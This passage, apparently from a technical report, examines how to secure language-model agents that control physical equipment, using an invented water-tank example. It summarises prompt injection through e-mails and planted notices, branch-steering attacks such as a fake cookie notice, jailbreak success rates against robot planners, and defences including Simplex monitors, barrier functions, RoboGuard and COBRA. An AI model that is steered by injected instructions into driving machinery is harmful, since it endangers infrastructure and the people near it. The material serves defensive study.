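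| Physical model | The level matches the last endorsed level plus the net flow since then | A slow drift, or a false level that fits a false pump status |

The checks work best together because they stop different attackers. Someone with tape can mislead the camera but not the pressure gauge, so the sensors disagree. An attacker on the network might alter all three readings to agree, as in the false-data attack on power grids, but could not produce valid signatures for them. The physical model can expose a replayed recording even if the attacker has stolen the signing keys. A contractor with access to the pump house might still defeat all three checks by disturbing every instrument slowly and in the same direction.

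The engineers also have to decide what the actor does when a reading fails. They can have the actor assume the highest level the water could have reached. If the last endorsed reading was 2.0 m and the pump has since run for four minutes with the valve closed, the water is at 3.0 m at most, and the pump can run for two more minutes before it could reach 3.5 m. The actor then has to stop the pump until another reading passes. This prevents a flood, but it also lets an attacker keep the tank from filling by making the sensors disagree.

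Some claims can't be checked against a second sensor. If an e-mail reports that a technician is about to clean the outlet pipe, the software can check only where the message came from. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but that doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the technician's account.

An agent can also ask the user for a critical value instead of taking it from untrusted input. COBRA, a defence for agents that operate a computer through its screen, accepts such a value only from the user's request or from a source that the plan has authorised. If neither provides the value, COBRA asks the user. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on 33 attacks. None succeeded with the rule in place, compared with 55% without it.

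### When observations have to change the plan

A physical agent must respond to its sensors while it carries out its plan. If a pipe bursts while the tank is filling, the agent should stop the pump. Critics can fairly argue that strict labels would prevent such reactions, and that operators would then grant so many exceptions that the labels no longer protected anything.

The benchmark results partly support this objection. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on the data in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and chat tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these on purpose. A tank agent ordered to follow any instructions in a maintenance e-mail would have the same problem, because no system of labels can permit that and also prevent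 strangers from choosing the action.

Most reactions at the tank are simpler and can go into the plan as branches. The planning model, or an engineer, writes these before any data arrive:

- If the level is below 1.5 m, fill the tank.
- If the level is above 3 m, stop the pump.
- If the reader sends "leak", stop the pump and call the operator.
- If the reader sends "cleaning" or "unclear", ask the operator before moving the valve.

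Observations can then select a branch of the plan but cannot add one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on computer screens, which are far less predictable than a tank. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the system succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt and completed 57% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Retrying is often possible in an office program, but not after a failed attempt has flooded a pump house.

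False observations can still lead an agent down the wrong branch of its plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan already has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The team tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and found attacks that got past each.

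Zingrillo and colleagues tested branch steering on tasks that included bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medication doses. It succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a plain two-model design. COBRA adds limits to each branch before any data arrive, such as the permitted destinations and values, and it checks the outgoing request instead of the click. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, but the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it broke the limits that COBRA enforces, so a harmful value within those limits would not have counted. COBRA completed 97% as many tasks as the plain two-model design, which itself completed fewer than an undefended agent.

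At the tank, a similar limit could let the filling branch run the pump for at most two minutes per reading. One false reading could then add at most 0.5 m of water. Two in a row could raise the level from 3.0 m to the rim, so the limit delays an overflow but does not replace endorsement.

CaMeLoT, the system from Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks combinations of steps. It maps every path the written plan could take and tests rules on all of them before any tool runs. One rule might forbid starting the pump between closing the valve and reopening it. CaMeLoT would reject a plan to close the valve and run the pump for ten minutes, even if each command were permitted on its own. It may also reject some safe plans, because it assumes loops could repeat any number of times. It checks one plan at a time, so it could miss a pump that another plan had already started.

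The company can also narrow the agent's job. Technicians could request valve work through a form with a login and fixed fields, while a separate agent with no access to the pump summarises ordinary e-mail for the staff. This is less convenient than a single agent that handles everything, but it leaves far fewer exceptions to approve. If an operator had to approve 50 requests a day and one in a thousand was malicious, a malicious request would arrive about every 20 days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. An operator who approves two valve closures a week is much more likely to notice something odd.

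The objection is therefore fairly weak for a water tank, where a few branches cover most situations, but much stronger for a household robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, where nearly every step depends on what its camera shows. The tests of CaMeL, FIDES and COBRA above used software tasks, so they don't show how much useful work such a robot would lose. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, found nearly four times as much work on attacks as on defences, and named the security of embodied agents as a gap.

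## Independent limits between the agent and the machinery

Labels and fixed plans restrict what can influence the agent, but a false reading that passes every check can still start the pump. The machinery therefore needs its own limits, which apply whatever the model outputs. The tank already has one, the float switch that cuts the pump's power at 3.8 m.

### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

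The float switch is a hard-wired interlock. The float rises with the water and opens a contact in the pump's power supply, which cuts power to the motor regardless of what commands the agent sends.

Plants where a failure could cause serious harm often have a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, a small logic controller and its own valves or circuit breakers, all separate from the ordinary controls. It acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and then it puts the process into a defined safe state. Engineers keep its logic short enough to test thoroughly, so the fixed-function assumption still holds for this system, though not for the agent.

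A fault in an idle device can go unnoticed until the device is needed, so engineers test it on a schedule and estimate how often it will fail when used. Suppose the float switch fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the agent's mistakes raise the water to the switch ten times a year, the company can expect a flood about once in ten years. If an attacker can make the water rise that high every day, it can expect one within about 100 days. Operators should treat each trip of the switch as a serious alarm, because every earlier protection has already failed.

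A safety system also loses much of its value if an attacker can reprogram it. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Someone had left the controllers' key switch in the programming position, which let the malware change their program. A float switch has no program to change, though anyone in the pump house could disable it by tying the float down.

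Interlocks cover only the hazards that engineers foresaw. The float switch prevents an overflow but doesn't stop the agent from draining the tank. An interlock that cuts the power is also suitable only where a sudden stop is safe, as it is for a pump. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone. Such a robot needs a second controller to end the movement in a controlled way.

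### The Simplex design

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce devices that override the main controller, which can be a person or a program, only when safety requires it.

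The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee to be safe
- a simple safe controller
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

At the tank, the agent is the high-performance controller, and the safe controller can only stop the pump. Once a minute, the monitor calculates what the water level would be a minute later if the agent's command were carried out. With the valve closed and the water at 3.5 m, full flow would raise it to 3.75 m, which is below the 3.8 m limit, so the agent stays in control. A minute later, full flow would raise it to 4.0 m, so the safe controller takes over and stops the pump.

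The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still succeed. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Similarly, if the pump kept delivering water for a minute after the command to stop, stopping it at a level of 3.79 m would be too late, because the water would go over the rim before the flow ended.

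Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof of safety does not depend on the main controller, so engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This is useful for agents because a supplier may replace the model several times a year. Commercial aviation requires the worst failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no realistic amount of testing could show that a language model meets that standard. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with an override.

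Simplex has also been used to defend against attackers. *S3A* (2012) uses it against malware that has infected the complex controller, and describes a version in which the safe controller and the monitor run on a separate chip. The separation matters because the guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains. If they shared a computer with the agent, an operating system crash could stop all three.

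*ADMITBench* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It cites Black-Box Simplex, a variant that works even when nobody can inspect the main controller's internals, and treats a model's advice to a plant as untrusted in the same way. However, *ADMITBench* is a benchmark that scores proposed actions and does not claim to be a certified protection layer.

### The barrier condition

A Simplex monitor leaves the agent's command alone until it takes over completely. A safety filter intervenes earlier and more gently, by replacing the command with the closest one that is safe. The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, written h. It is positive when the system is inside its safe range, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands for which

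h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

where γ is a fixed number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The safety margin h can therefore shrink by at most the fraction γ in one step. After k steps it is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, which cannot be negative if the system started in the safe range. Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, give this result and a condition it depends on. From every safe state, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality. At the tank, stopping the pump always does.

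Suppose the engineers replace the interlock at 3.5 m with such a filter and fit a pump with adjustable speed. The outlet is closed, h = 3.8 − level, γ is 0.5 and each step lasts one minute. At 3.5 m the margin h is 0.3 m. At least 0.15 m must remain a minute later, so the level may rise by no more than 0.15 m. Full flow would raise it by 0.25 m, so the filter cuts the pump to 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 60% of full flow.

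The table follows an agent that keeps asking for full flow, starting at 3.0 m.

| Minute | Level at the start (m) | Margin h (m) | Largest rise allowed (m) | Pump speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 60% |
| 4 | 3.65 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 30% |
| 5 | 3.725 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 15% |

After ten minutes the water is just below 3.8 m. Without the filter, it would have reached the rim after four.

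The value of γ sets how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 1, it allows full flow up to 3.55 m, and with γ = 0.2, it starts to slow the pump at 2.55 m. A small γ leaves more room for error but makes the last part of every filling very slow.

Because the condition applies to the state of the tank, it also covers the flood caused by closing the valve while the pump is running. If the agent closes the valve at 3.5 m with the pump at full speed, the filter cuts the pump to 60%. The filter must control both devices to do this.

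Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the process model behind it. The tank's filter tolerates fairly large model errors because it measures the level again every minute. The pump would have to deliver more than twice its expected flow to push the level past 3.8 m within a step. But the filter can't slow water from a burst supply pipe.

The same condition can keep every corner of a moving robot inside a region free of obstacles. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran this ten times a second on the onboard computer of a real wheeled robot. Their robot could also end up safe but stuck if the free region around it did not extend towards its goal.

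### Why the limit needs its own sensors

Suppose the filter uses the same three level sensors as the agent, and an attacker makes them all read 1.5 m low. The water is at 3.5 m, but the filter receives 2.0 m. It calculates a margin of 1.8 m, permits a rise of 0.9 m and allows full flow. A minute later the water is at 3.75 m, the filter receives 2.25 m and it allows full flow again. The tank overflows after two minutes, even though the filter applied its condition correctly at every step.

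The float switch would cut the power after 72 seconds, because it doesn't use those sensors. An independent limit therefore needs its own sensor, with a separate cable and power supply, and its own means of stopping the machine. A sensor that relies on a different physical effect is even better. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where different algorithms share fewer faults than copies of one algorithm.

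Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, developed a filter for systems where some sensors may give false readings and nobody knows which. Engineers first assume a maximum number of sensors that an attacker could control. For every group of sensors that could be the uncompromised ones, the filter then finds the system states consistent with that group's recent readings. It allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition for all of those states.

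If the tank had two separate gauges, one reading 2.0 m and the other 3.5 m, the filter would not need to identify the false one. If at most one gauge is under attack, either reading could be correct. A command that is safe at 3.5 m is also safe at 2.0 m, so the pump would run at 60%. This protection fails if the attacker controls both gauges.

Tan and colleagues tested the filter on a drone that had two sets of position and velocity readings. Under a sensor attack, the drone stayed inside its permitted area with the new filter but left the area without it. Their proof assumes that a suitable command always exists, which they say is hard to check in general. In the tests, the drone was told to hold still whenever the filter found no suitable command.

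Separate sensing is harder to arrange when the hazard is a person. In a kitchen, h might be the distance to the nearest person, but if the filter gets that distance from the planner's camera, a blurred picture causes errors in both. A laser scanner on the robot's base can measure the distance to whatever is there without recognising it. The robot will then also slow down for a chair, which is an acceptable drawback.

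### RoboGuard's written rules

Limits on single quantities such as speed or force don't prevent every danger. A robot can stay within them and still park in front of an emergency exit. RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), checks the robot's plan instead.

Before the robot starts work, a designer writes a few general rules, such as not harming anyone. While the robot works, a language model receives these rules and a map of the surroundings, but never the user's request. It uses them to derive specific rules for the place, such as not entering a region where a person is standing. It writes these in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. Ordinary software then checks the planner's proposal against the rules and substitutes a compliant plan if the proposal breaks them.

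The main tests ran 210 trials per attack, covering seven kinds of harmful request, each worded ten ways, in three simulated settings.

| Attack on the planner | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

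On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the robot had no guardrail and with none when it had RoboGuard. With RoboGuard, the robot also completed all ten safe tasks, but ten is too few to measure the false alarm rate.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the derived rules, but not that the rules are right. The remaining failures came from rules that the model had missed or got wrong. To write the right rules, the model had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the rules, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

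RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures, and they leave that problem to other safeguards. Their strongest attacker had access to the map's contents, but they did not test a falsified map. If the camera misses a person, the model has no basis for writing a rule about that person.

### PROTEA and its false alarms

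*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the *MuTRAP* trigger attack, uses a language model instead of formal rules to judge the plan. Software first cuts the description of the room down to the objects involved in the plan. The model then judges one step at a time, given the steps before it. If it accepts a step, a second call to the model predicts how the room will change, and the model judges the next step from that predicted state. This is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps that are harmless on their own.

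To test PROTEA, the team inserted harmful behaviour into 750 household plans, drawing on 91 examples they had written by hand. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The team compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the model judges the whole plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

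| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these three models, judging step by step increased false alarms and caught few additional harmful plans. The models flagged harmless steps that looked suspicious on their own, such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA, the step-by-step method, did help three weaker judges. When judging whole plans, Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of harmful plans and Mixtral 53.2%, and PROTEA raised both figures substantially. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science.

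Precision would be much lower in an ordinary home, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and one plan in a thousand is harmful. Out of 1,000 plans, it would flag about 51, of which about 50 would be harmless, and the owner would probably switch the judge off within a week.

### When the checker is a language model

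A float switch has a known failure rate and few ways to fail, whereas a language model that judges plans has only a success rate on past tests, and an attacker can look for inputs outside those tests. PROTEA assumes a trustworthy judge and a correct description of the room. If a planted notice got into that description, it could influence the judge as well as the planner.

Using different models for the agent and its safeguard is one way to avoid shared failures. *GURU* notes that the main concern in nuclear plants is a fault shared by every copy of the same software, and that the established defence is to use different designs. But RoboGuard used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the rules, and still stopped most attacks, because the attacker's request never reached the instance that wrote the rules. Separate inputs may matter more than separate models, although a system could use both.

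The tank's engineers could also allow a checking model to lower the filter's limit but never to raise it. The model could, for example, lower the limit from 3.8 m to 3.0 m when an e-mail mentions a cracked wall. If an attacker took over the model, the worst result would be a tank that holds less water than it should. If the model could also approve exceptions, it would give attackers another way to reach the pump.

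### Impact tiers

A company still has to decide which commands may run immediately, which need a person and which the system should refuse. Ranathunga and colleagues propose five tiers of physical impact for making this decision.

| Tier | Possible consequence | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, purely digital | Allows and records it |
| 1 | Fully reversible | Allows and records it |
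| 2 | Reversible with effort, minor risk | Allows it if the agent's trust score is high enough, otherwise asks a person |
| 3 | Damage to equipment or minor injury | Asks a person, and refuses if nobody answers in time |
| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Refuses unless two people have authorised it beforehand |

Each command gets separate ratings for the tool, the values in the command and the surroundings, and the highest rating applies. At the tank, the pump tool might be rated 1. A ten-minute run could raise the rating to 2, and a closed outlet with the water at 3.5 m could raise it to 3. If a technician were inside the outlet pipe, the rating would be 4.

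Taking the highest rating limits the effect of false sensor readings. An attacker who hides the technician from the camera can remove the 4, but cannot lower the command's rating below the one set by its tool and values. Engineers can therefore give a dangerous tool a high rating that doesn't depend on any sensor, though this leads to more approval requests when nothing is wrong.

The tiers belong to a larger model with 25 kinds of rule, including rules on the agent's identity, the origin of its input and the combined effect of a sequence of commands. For each of their five classes of attack, Ranathunga and colleagues identify at least one rule each for detecting, preventing and containing the attack. This analysis is theoretical, as they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules. They planned to test it against attacks later.

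### What a person can approve

Human approval suits actions that are rare, slow to cause harm and easy to check. Closing the outlet valve for cleaning is a good example, because the operator can call the technician first. The table applies these criteria to other actions at the tank.

| Action | Time before harm | Suitable for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Start the pump at 2.0 m, valve closed | 8 minutes | Yes, if the operator has a separate level gauge |
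| Start the pump at 3.5 m, valve closed | 2 minutes | Hardly, a fixed limit should act |
| Stop the pump | Every second counts | No, it should never wait |
| Raise the limit of 3.8 m | None until the next filling | Yes, by two people at the tank |

The third row shows a danger in any rule that refuses a command when nobody answers. The rule is safe for "start pump", but applying it to "stop pump" could cause the flood it was meant to prevent.

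*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that people give limited protection when they notice a problem too late, or lack the information, time or authority to act. The F-16 instructor had the information and recognised the danger at once, but he could only call over the radio. In a plant, a junior operator who is suspicious of the agent might hesitate to stop production without a manager's consent. The company can easily remove that obstacle by allowing anyone on shift to stop the pump.

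False displays are harder to guard against because they mislead careful operators as well as careless ones. If the sensors read 1.5 m low and the water is at 3.5 m, the approval screen shows 2.0 m. The operator calculates that the water will take eight minutes to reach the rim, approves the filling and goes to check another tank, but the water reaches the rim in two minutes. Stuxnet misled the operators at Natanz in a similar way by replaying normal values to their screens.

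An approval screen should therefore show the exact command and the tank level from an instrument that doesn't supply or relay the agent's readings. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute because the text that misled the agent may also have shaped it. At a small site, a glass tube on the side of the tank and a camera connected directly to the control room would be enough.

### Safe commands for the wrong task

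Engineers can add a second barrier, h = level − 1.0, to stop the agent from draining the tank below 1 m. The level then stays between 1.0 and 3.8 m whatever the AI model outputs, as long as the sensors and the process model are accurate. The tank holds 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 cubic metres of water between those levels. A stranger could use an e-mail to make the agent release all of it the night before the town needs it, and neither barrier would prevent this.

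More limits would help with particular abuses. For instance, a cap on pump starts per hour would prevent an attacker from wearing out the motor. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that even dependable control cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorised. The level sensor gives the same readings whether the operator or a stranger ordered the water released. No device at the pump prevents the agent from e-mailing the pump-house code, either.

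The company needs to know who gave such orders, which takes labels on the data or a call to the operator. The barriers limit the damage if the company gets this wrong. A forged order may leave the town short of water in the morning, but the pump house will not flood and the tank will still hold its last metre of water.

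## Official guidance on where agents may be placed

A water company has to decide whether to connect an agent to a pump at all before it relies on barriers at the pump to limit the harm the agent can do. Since late 2025, security agencies have published advice relevant to this decision, all of it voluntary. The most detailed advice on industrial plants covers agents only briefly. Agencies have written about agents more fully, but mainly for office systems.

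### Language models on the office side

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA and ASD's ACSC on 3 December 2025, sorts the uses of AI by Purdue level. Nine agencies from seven countries back it. The examples in the last column are for the invented water company.

| Purdue level | Uses of AI in the guidance | At the water company |
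|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices supply data for training models | Past readings from the level sensors |
| 1 | Some controllers run small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies | The pump's controller notices an unusual motor current |
| 2 | Models look for early signs of faults and alert operators | A warning that the outlet valve is sticking |
| 3 | Models predict maintenance needs and support operators' decisions | A suggestion to service the pump next month |
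| 4 and 5 | Language models and agents improve business processes and analyse plant data | A summary of the month's pumping costs |

The table describes established and potential uses and does not set rules. The tank agent belongs at levels 4 and 5 by type, but its commands take effect at levels 0 and 1. A company that looks only at where the software runs could therefore conclude that it has followed the guidance, even though the agent opens and closes the valve.

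The firmest advice, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. Their reason is reliability, since a model can invent a plausible but false answer even when nobody is attacking the plant.

The guidance does not define where a safety decision begins. Starting the pump is an ordinary operating decision while the float switch works, but if the switch has failed, the same command determines whether the pump house floods. On a narrow reading, a company could let the agent run the pump as long as fixed limits stay outside the agent's control, but the rest of the guidance supports a stricter reading.

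### Data out, advice back

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI system without giving it lasting access. When data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through audited buffers. At the tank, the plant could send the level and a camera image to a server every minute. The agent would read them there and have no connection to the pump.

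This removes the agent's route back into the plant, though the company would still need to limit its access to outgoing mail.

The agent can then only give advice. The agencies suggest that operators put an AI system's recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. An attack can then reach the plant through the operator, for example if a stranger's e-mail leads the agent to recommend closing the outlet during pumping and the operator follows the recommendation. The agencies therefore want staff to keep their manual skills and to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, which at the tank could mean looking at the water.

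The guidance does not rule out direct control by AI, but it advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. When AI changes the control logic, a safety threshold or a reading from an alternative sensor can trigger human intervention. The reinforcement-learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant are therefore compatible with the guidance in principle, though they would require more caution than a maintenance forecast.

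Owners should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI and set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. The tank's fallback could be a plain controller that starts the pump at 1.5 m and stops it at 3.0 m.

An attack on the sensors could defeat this plan in two ways. If all three sensors read 1.5 m low, the agent's commands will look sensible for the level it receives, so a threshold based on its performance might never trigger the fallback. If the fallback uses the same sensors, it would stop the pump only at a true level of 4.5 m, half a metre above the rim. The guidance recommends alternative sensors for checking AI output but does not specify them for the fallback.

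A company may also acquire an AI connection without planning to. The agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access. They advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to its supplier, and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features. They acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet a plant's strict safety standards.

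### Permissions and approvals for agents

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence and often publish security advice together. Their guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC), deals mainly with agents built on language models and introduced into IT environments. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April.

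Its general rule is that organisations should use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. This is stricter than anything in the December guidance. A water company that followed the rule would not let the agent run a pump that could flood a building.

Much of the detailed advice concerns privilege. An agent should have access only to what its current task requires, and the system should check the agent's permission at every request. In one scenario, a purchasing agent has access to e-mail, contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's authority. ASD's ACSC identifies this as a confused deputy, the problem Hardy described with the compiler.

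Narrow permissions would reduce the risk at the tank but not remove it. The company could give the agent permission to use the pump for one filling and withdraw it after ten minutes. An e-mail that arrived during those ten minutes could still cause the agent to misuse the pump.

The guidance also recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what one agent passes to another. This resembles splitting the tank agent into a reader and an actor. However, the guidance does not require fixed message formats between the roles, so a company could let two agents exchange free text and still believe it had separated them.

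ASD's ACSC advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, widening their access and autonomy as experience grows and reducing both after failures. ENEOS took a similar approach at its chemical plant. Staged adoption helps reveal ordinary mistakes but is less useful against attackers, who can wait until an agent has access to equipment such as a pump before sending the first malicious e-mail. A year without incidents may therefore mean only that nobody has tried to attack the agent.

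A person should approve each high-impact action beforehand. The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, so the agent can't exempt itself. The examples of high-impact actions are all digital: system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

The guidance mentions critical infrastructure but hardly addresses physical effects, and it refers readers to the December document for governance in OT. Some of its advice would need changes before it could protect machinery. For example, under the guidance an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person, but if the tank agent stops while filling the tank, the pump may keep running until the tank overflows. Engineers have to specify a safe state for the pump as well as for the software.

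One recommendation that carries over well is to use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that arise from interactions between software, people and equipment, even when every part works as designed. A team using it might well discover that closing the valve is dangerous during a pump run, but would still have to consider plans that the agent has not yet made.

### Zero trust inside the plant

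The December guidance is meant to keep attackers from using AI to get into the plant, while zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside. The Pentagon listed 105 zero trust activities and outcomes for OT in November 2025, 84 of them minimum targets, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*. Five US agencies and departments followed with broader advice in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026).

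CISA still considers segmentation into zones and conduits one of the most effective protections in OT, but warns that people can bridge a supposedly isolated network or write rules that allow too much traffic. It recommends continuous checks and smaller boundaries inside the existing ones, down to a single data tag (a named value in a controller).

At the tank, the agent could be allowed to read the level and write to the pump and valve tags, but not to write to the tag for the high-level limit. Then even an attacker who fully controlled the agent could not raise the limit through its normal connection.

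The advice also calls for plants to separate safety systems from ordinary controls, and office logins from plant logins, so that layers are more independent. CISA ranks signing above encryption for most OT messages. Encryption can add delay, and an expired certificate is less likely to halt the plant if the messages remain readable. Signing helps verify where a reading came from but not whether it is accurate.

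The document gives no advice on AI agents. It uses the word "agent" only for monitoring software installed on a computer. Its access rules cover people, suppliers and devices, and the tank agent could comply with all of these rules while following instructions in a stranger's e-mail.

Monitoring might not catch the command either. Like NIST, CISA suggests comparing activity with a record of what is normal. An agent that composes new plans makes the plant less predictable, which leads to more false alarms or requires a looser definition of normal. The document's other method, defining which behaviour is valid for the process, may work better. A rule against pumping with the outlet shut above 3.5 m would apply whether or not the agent's plan was unusual.

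The NSA issued its own zero trust advice for defence and national security systems on 8 October, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the agency acknowledged that adding AI to operational technology creates new risks and new opportunities for disruption. Later that month, US agencies published practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review, the practices give unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as an example but treat actions produced by prompt injection as instructed.

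A laboratory test that month gave some support to the warnings about segmentation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that AI models met all eight attack objectives in a segmented test plant, where one supervisory gateway had live sessions with fourteen devices. Booz Allen, which sells security services, used AI as the attacker, so the test gives no evidence about how a deployed plant agent would behave.

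### Rules for machinery and robots

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, binds manufacturers who sell machinery in the EU. Its text sets 20 January 2027 as the date it starts to apply. It replaces a 2006 directive that has no explicit requirement on cyberattacks.

Under the new rules, connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it.

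These rules clearly cover an attacker who changes the program in a safety controller. The notice beside the tank's gauge is a harder case because it changes no software or stored data. A regulator could still treat it as a foreseeable malicious attempt, especially now that researchers have published tests of such notices.

The regulation also requires control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An independent body must assess any component with such behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A language model that its developer trains once and then leaves unchanged may not count as self-evolving. A manufacturer could avoid part of this question by keeping the model out of the safety functions, as the December guidance also recommends.

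ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. It is not a law, but contracts and regulators can refer to it. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition and added cybersecurity requirements, but only for threats that affect the robot's safety. The standard does not cover household robots.

### Assumptions that remain in the guidance

None of the security agencies' documents relies on all six assumptions of layered security, but each assumption survives somewhere in their advice.

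| Assumption | Advice that departs from it | Advice that still relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| True reading | Operators check AI output against other sensors | Signatures establish where a reading came from |
| Data only | Agents may receive malicious instructions in e-mails and web pages | Plant guidance has no specific defence against signs or speech that sensors pick up |
| Fixed function | Agents may combine tools in unforeseen ways | Monitoring learns the plant's stable behaviour |
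| Composition | STPA looks for harmful interactions | Access controls judge each request separately |
| Checked crossing | One-way transfer removes the route back into the plant | Firewalls and approved gateways control the routes that remain |
| Independence | Safety systems and plant logins are separate | A second AI agent checks the first |

The checked-crossing and independence assumptions matter most. Both can still hold reasonably well if the company sends data out in one direction and leaves control to simple devices. The agent then has no route for sending commands that a firewall would need to check, and its failure does not disable the controller or the float switch.

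If the company gives the agent a route to the pump, both assumptions become doubtful again. The official advice still offers useful limits on permissions, but none of these documents sets a test that an agent must pass before running a pump.
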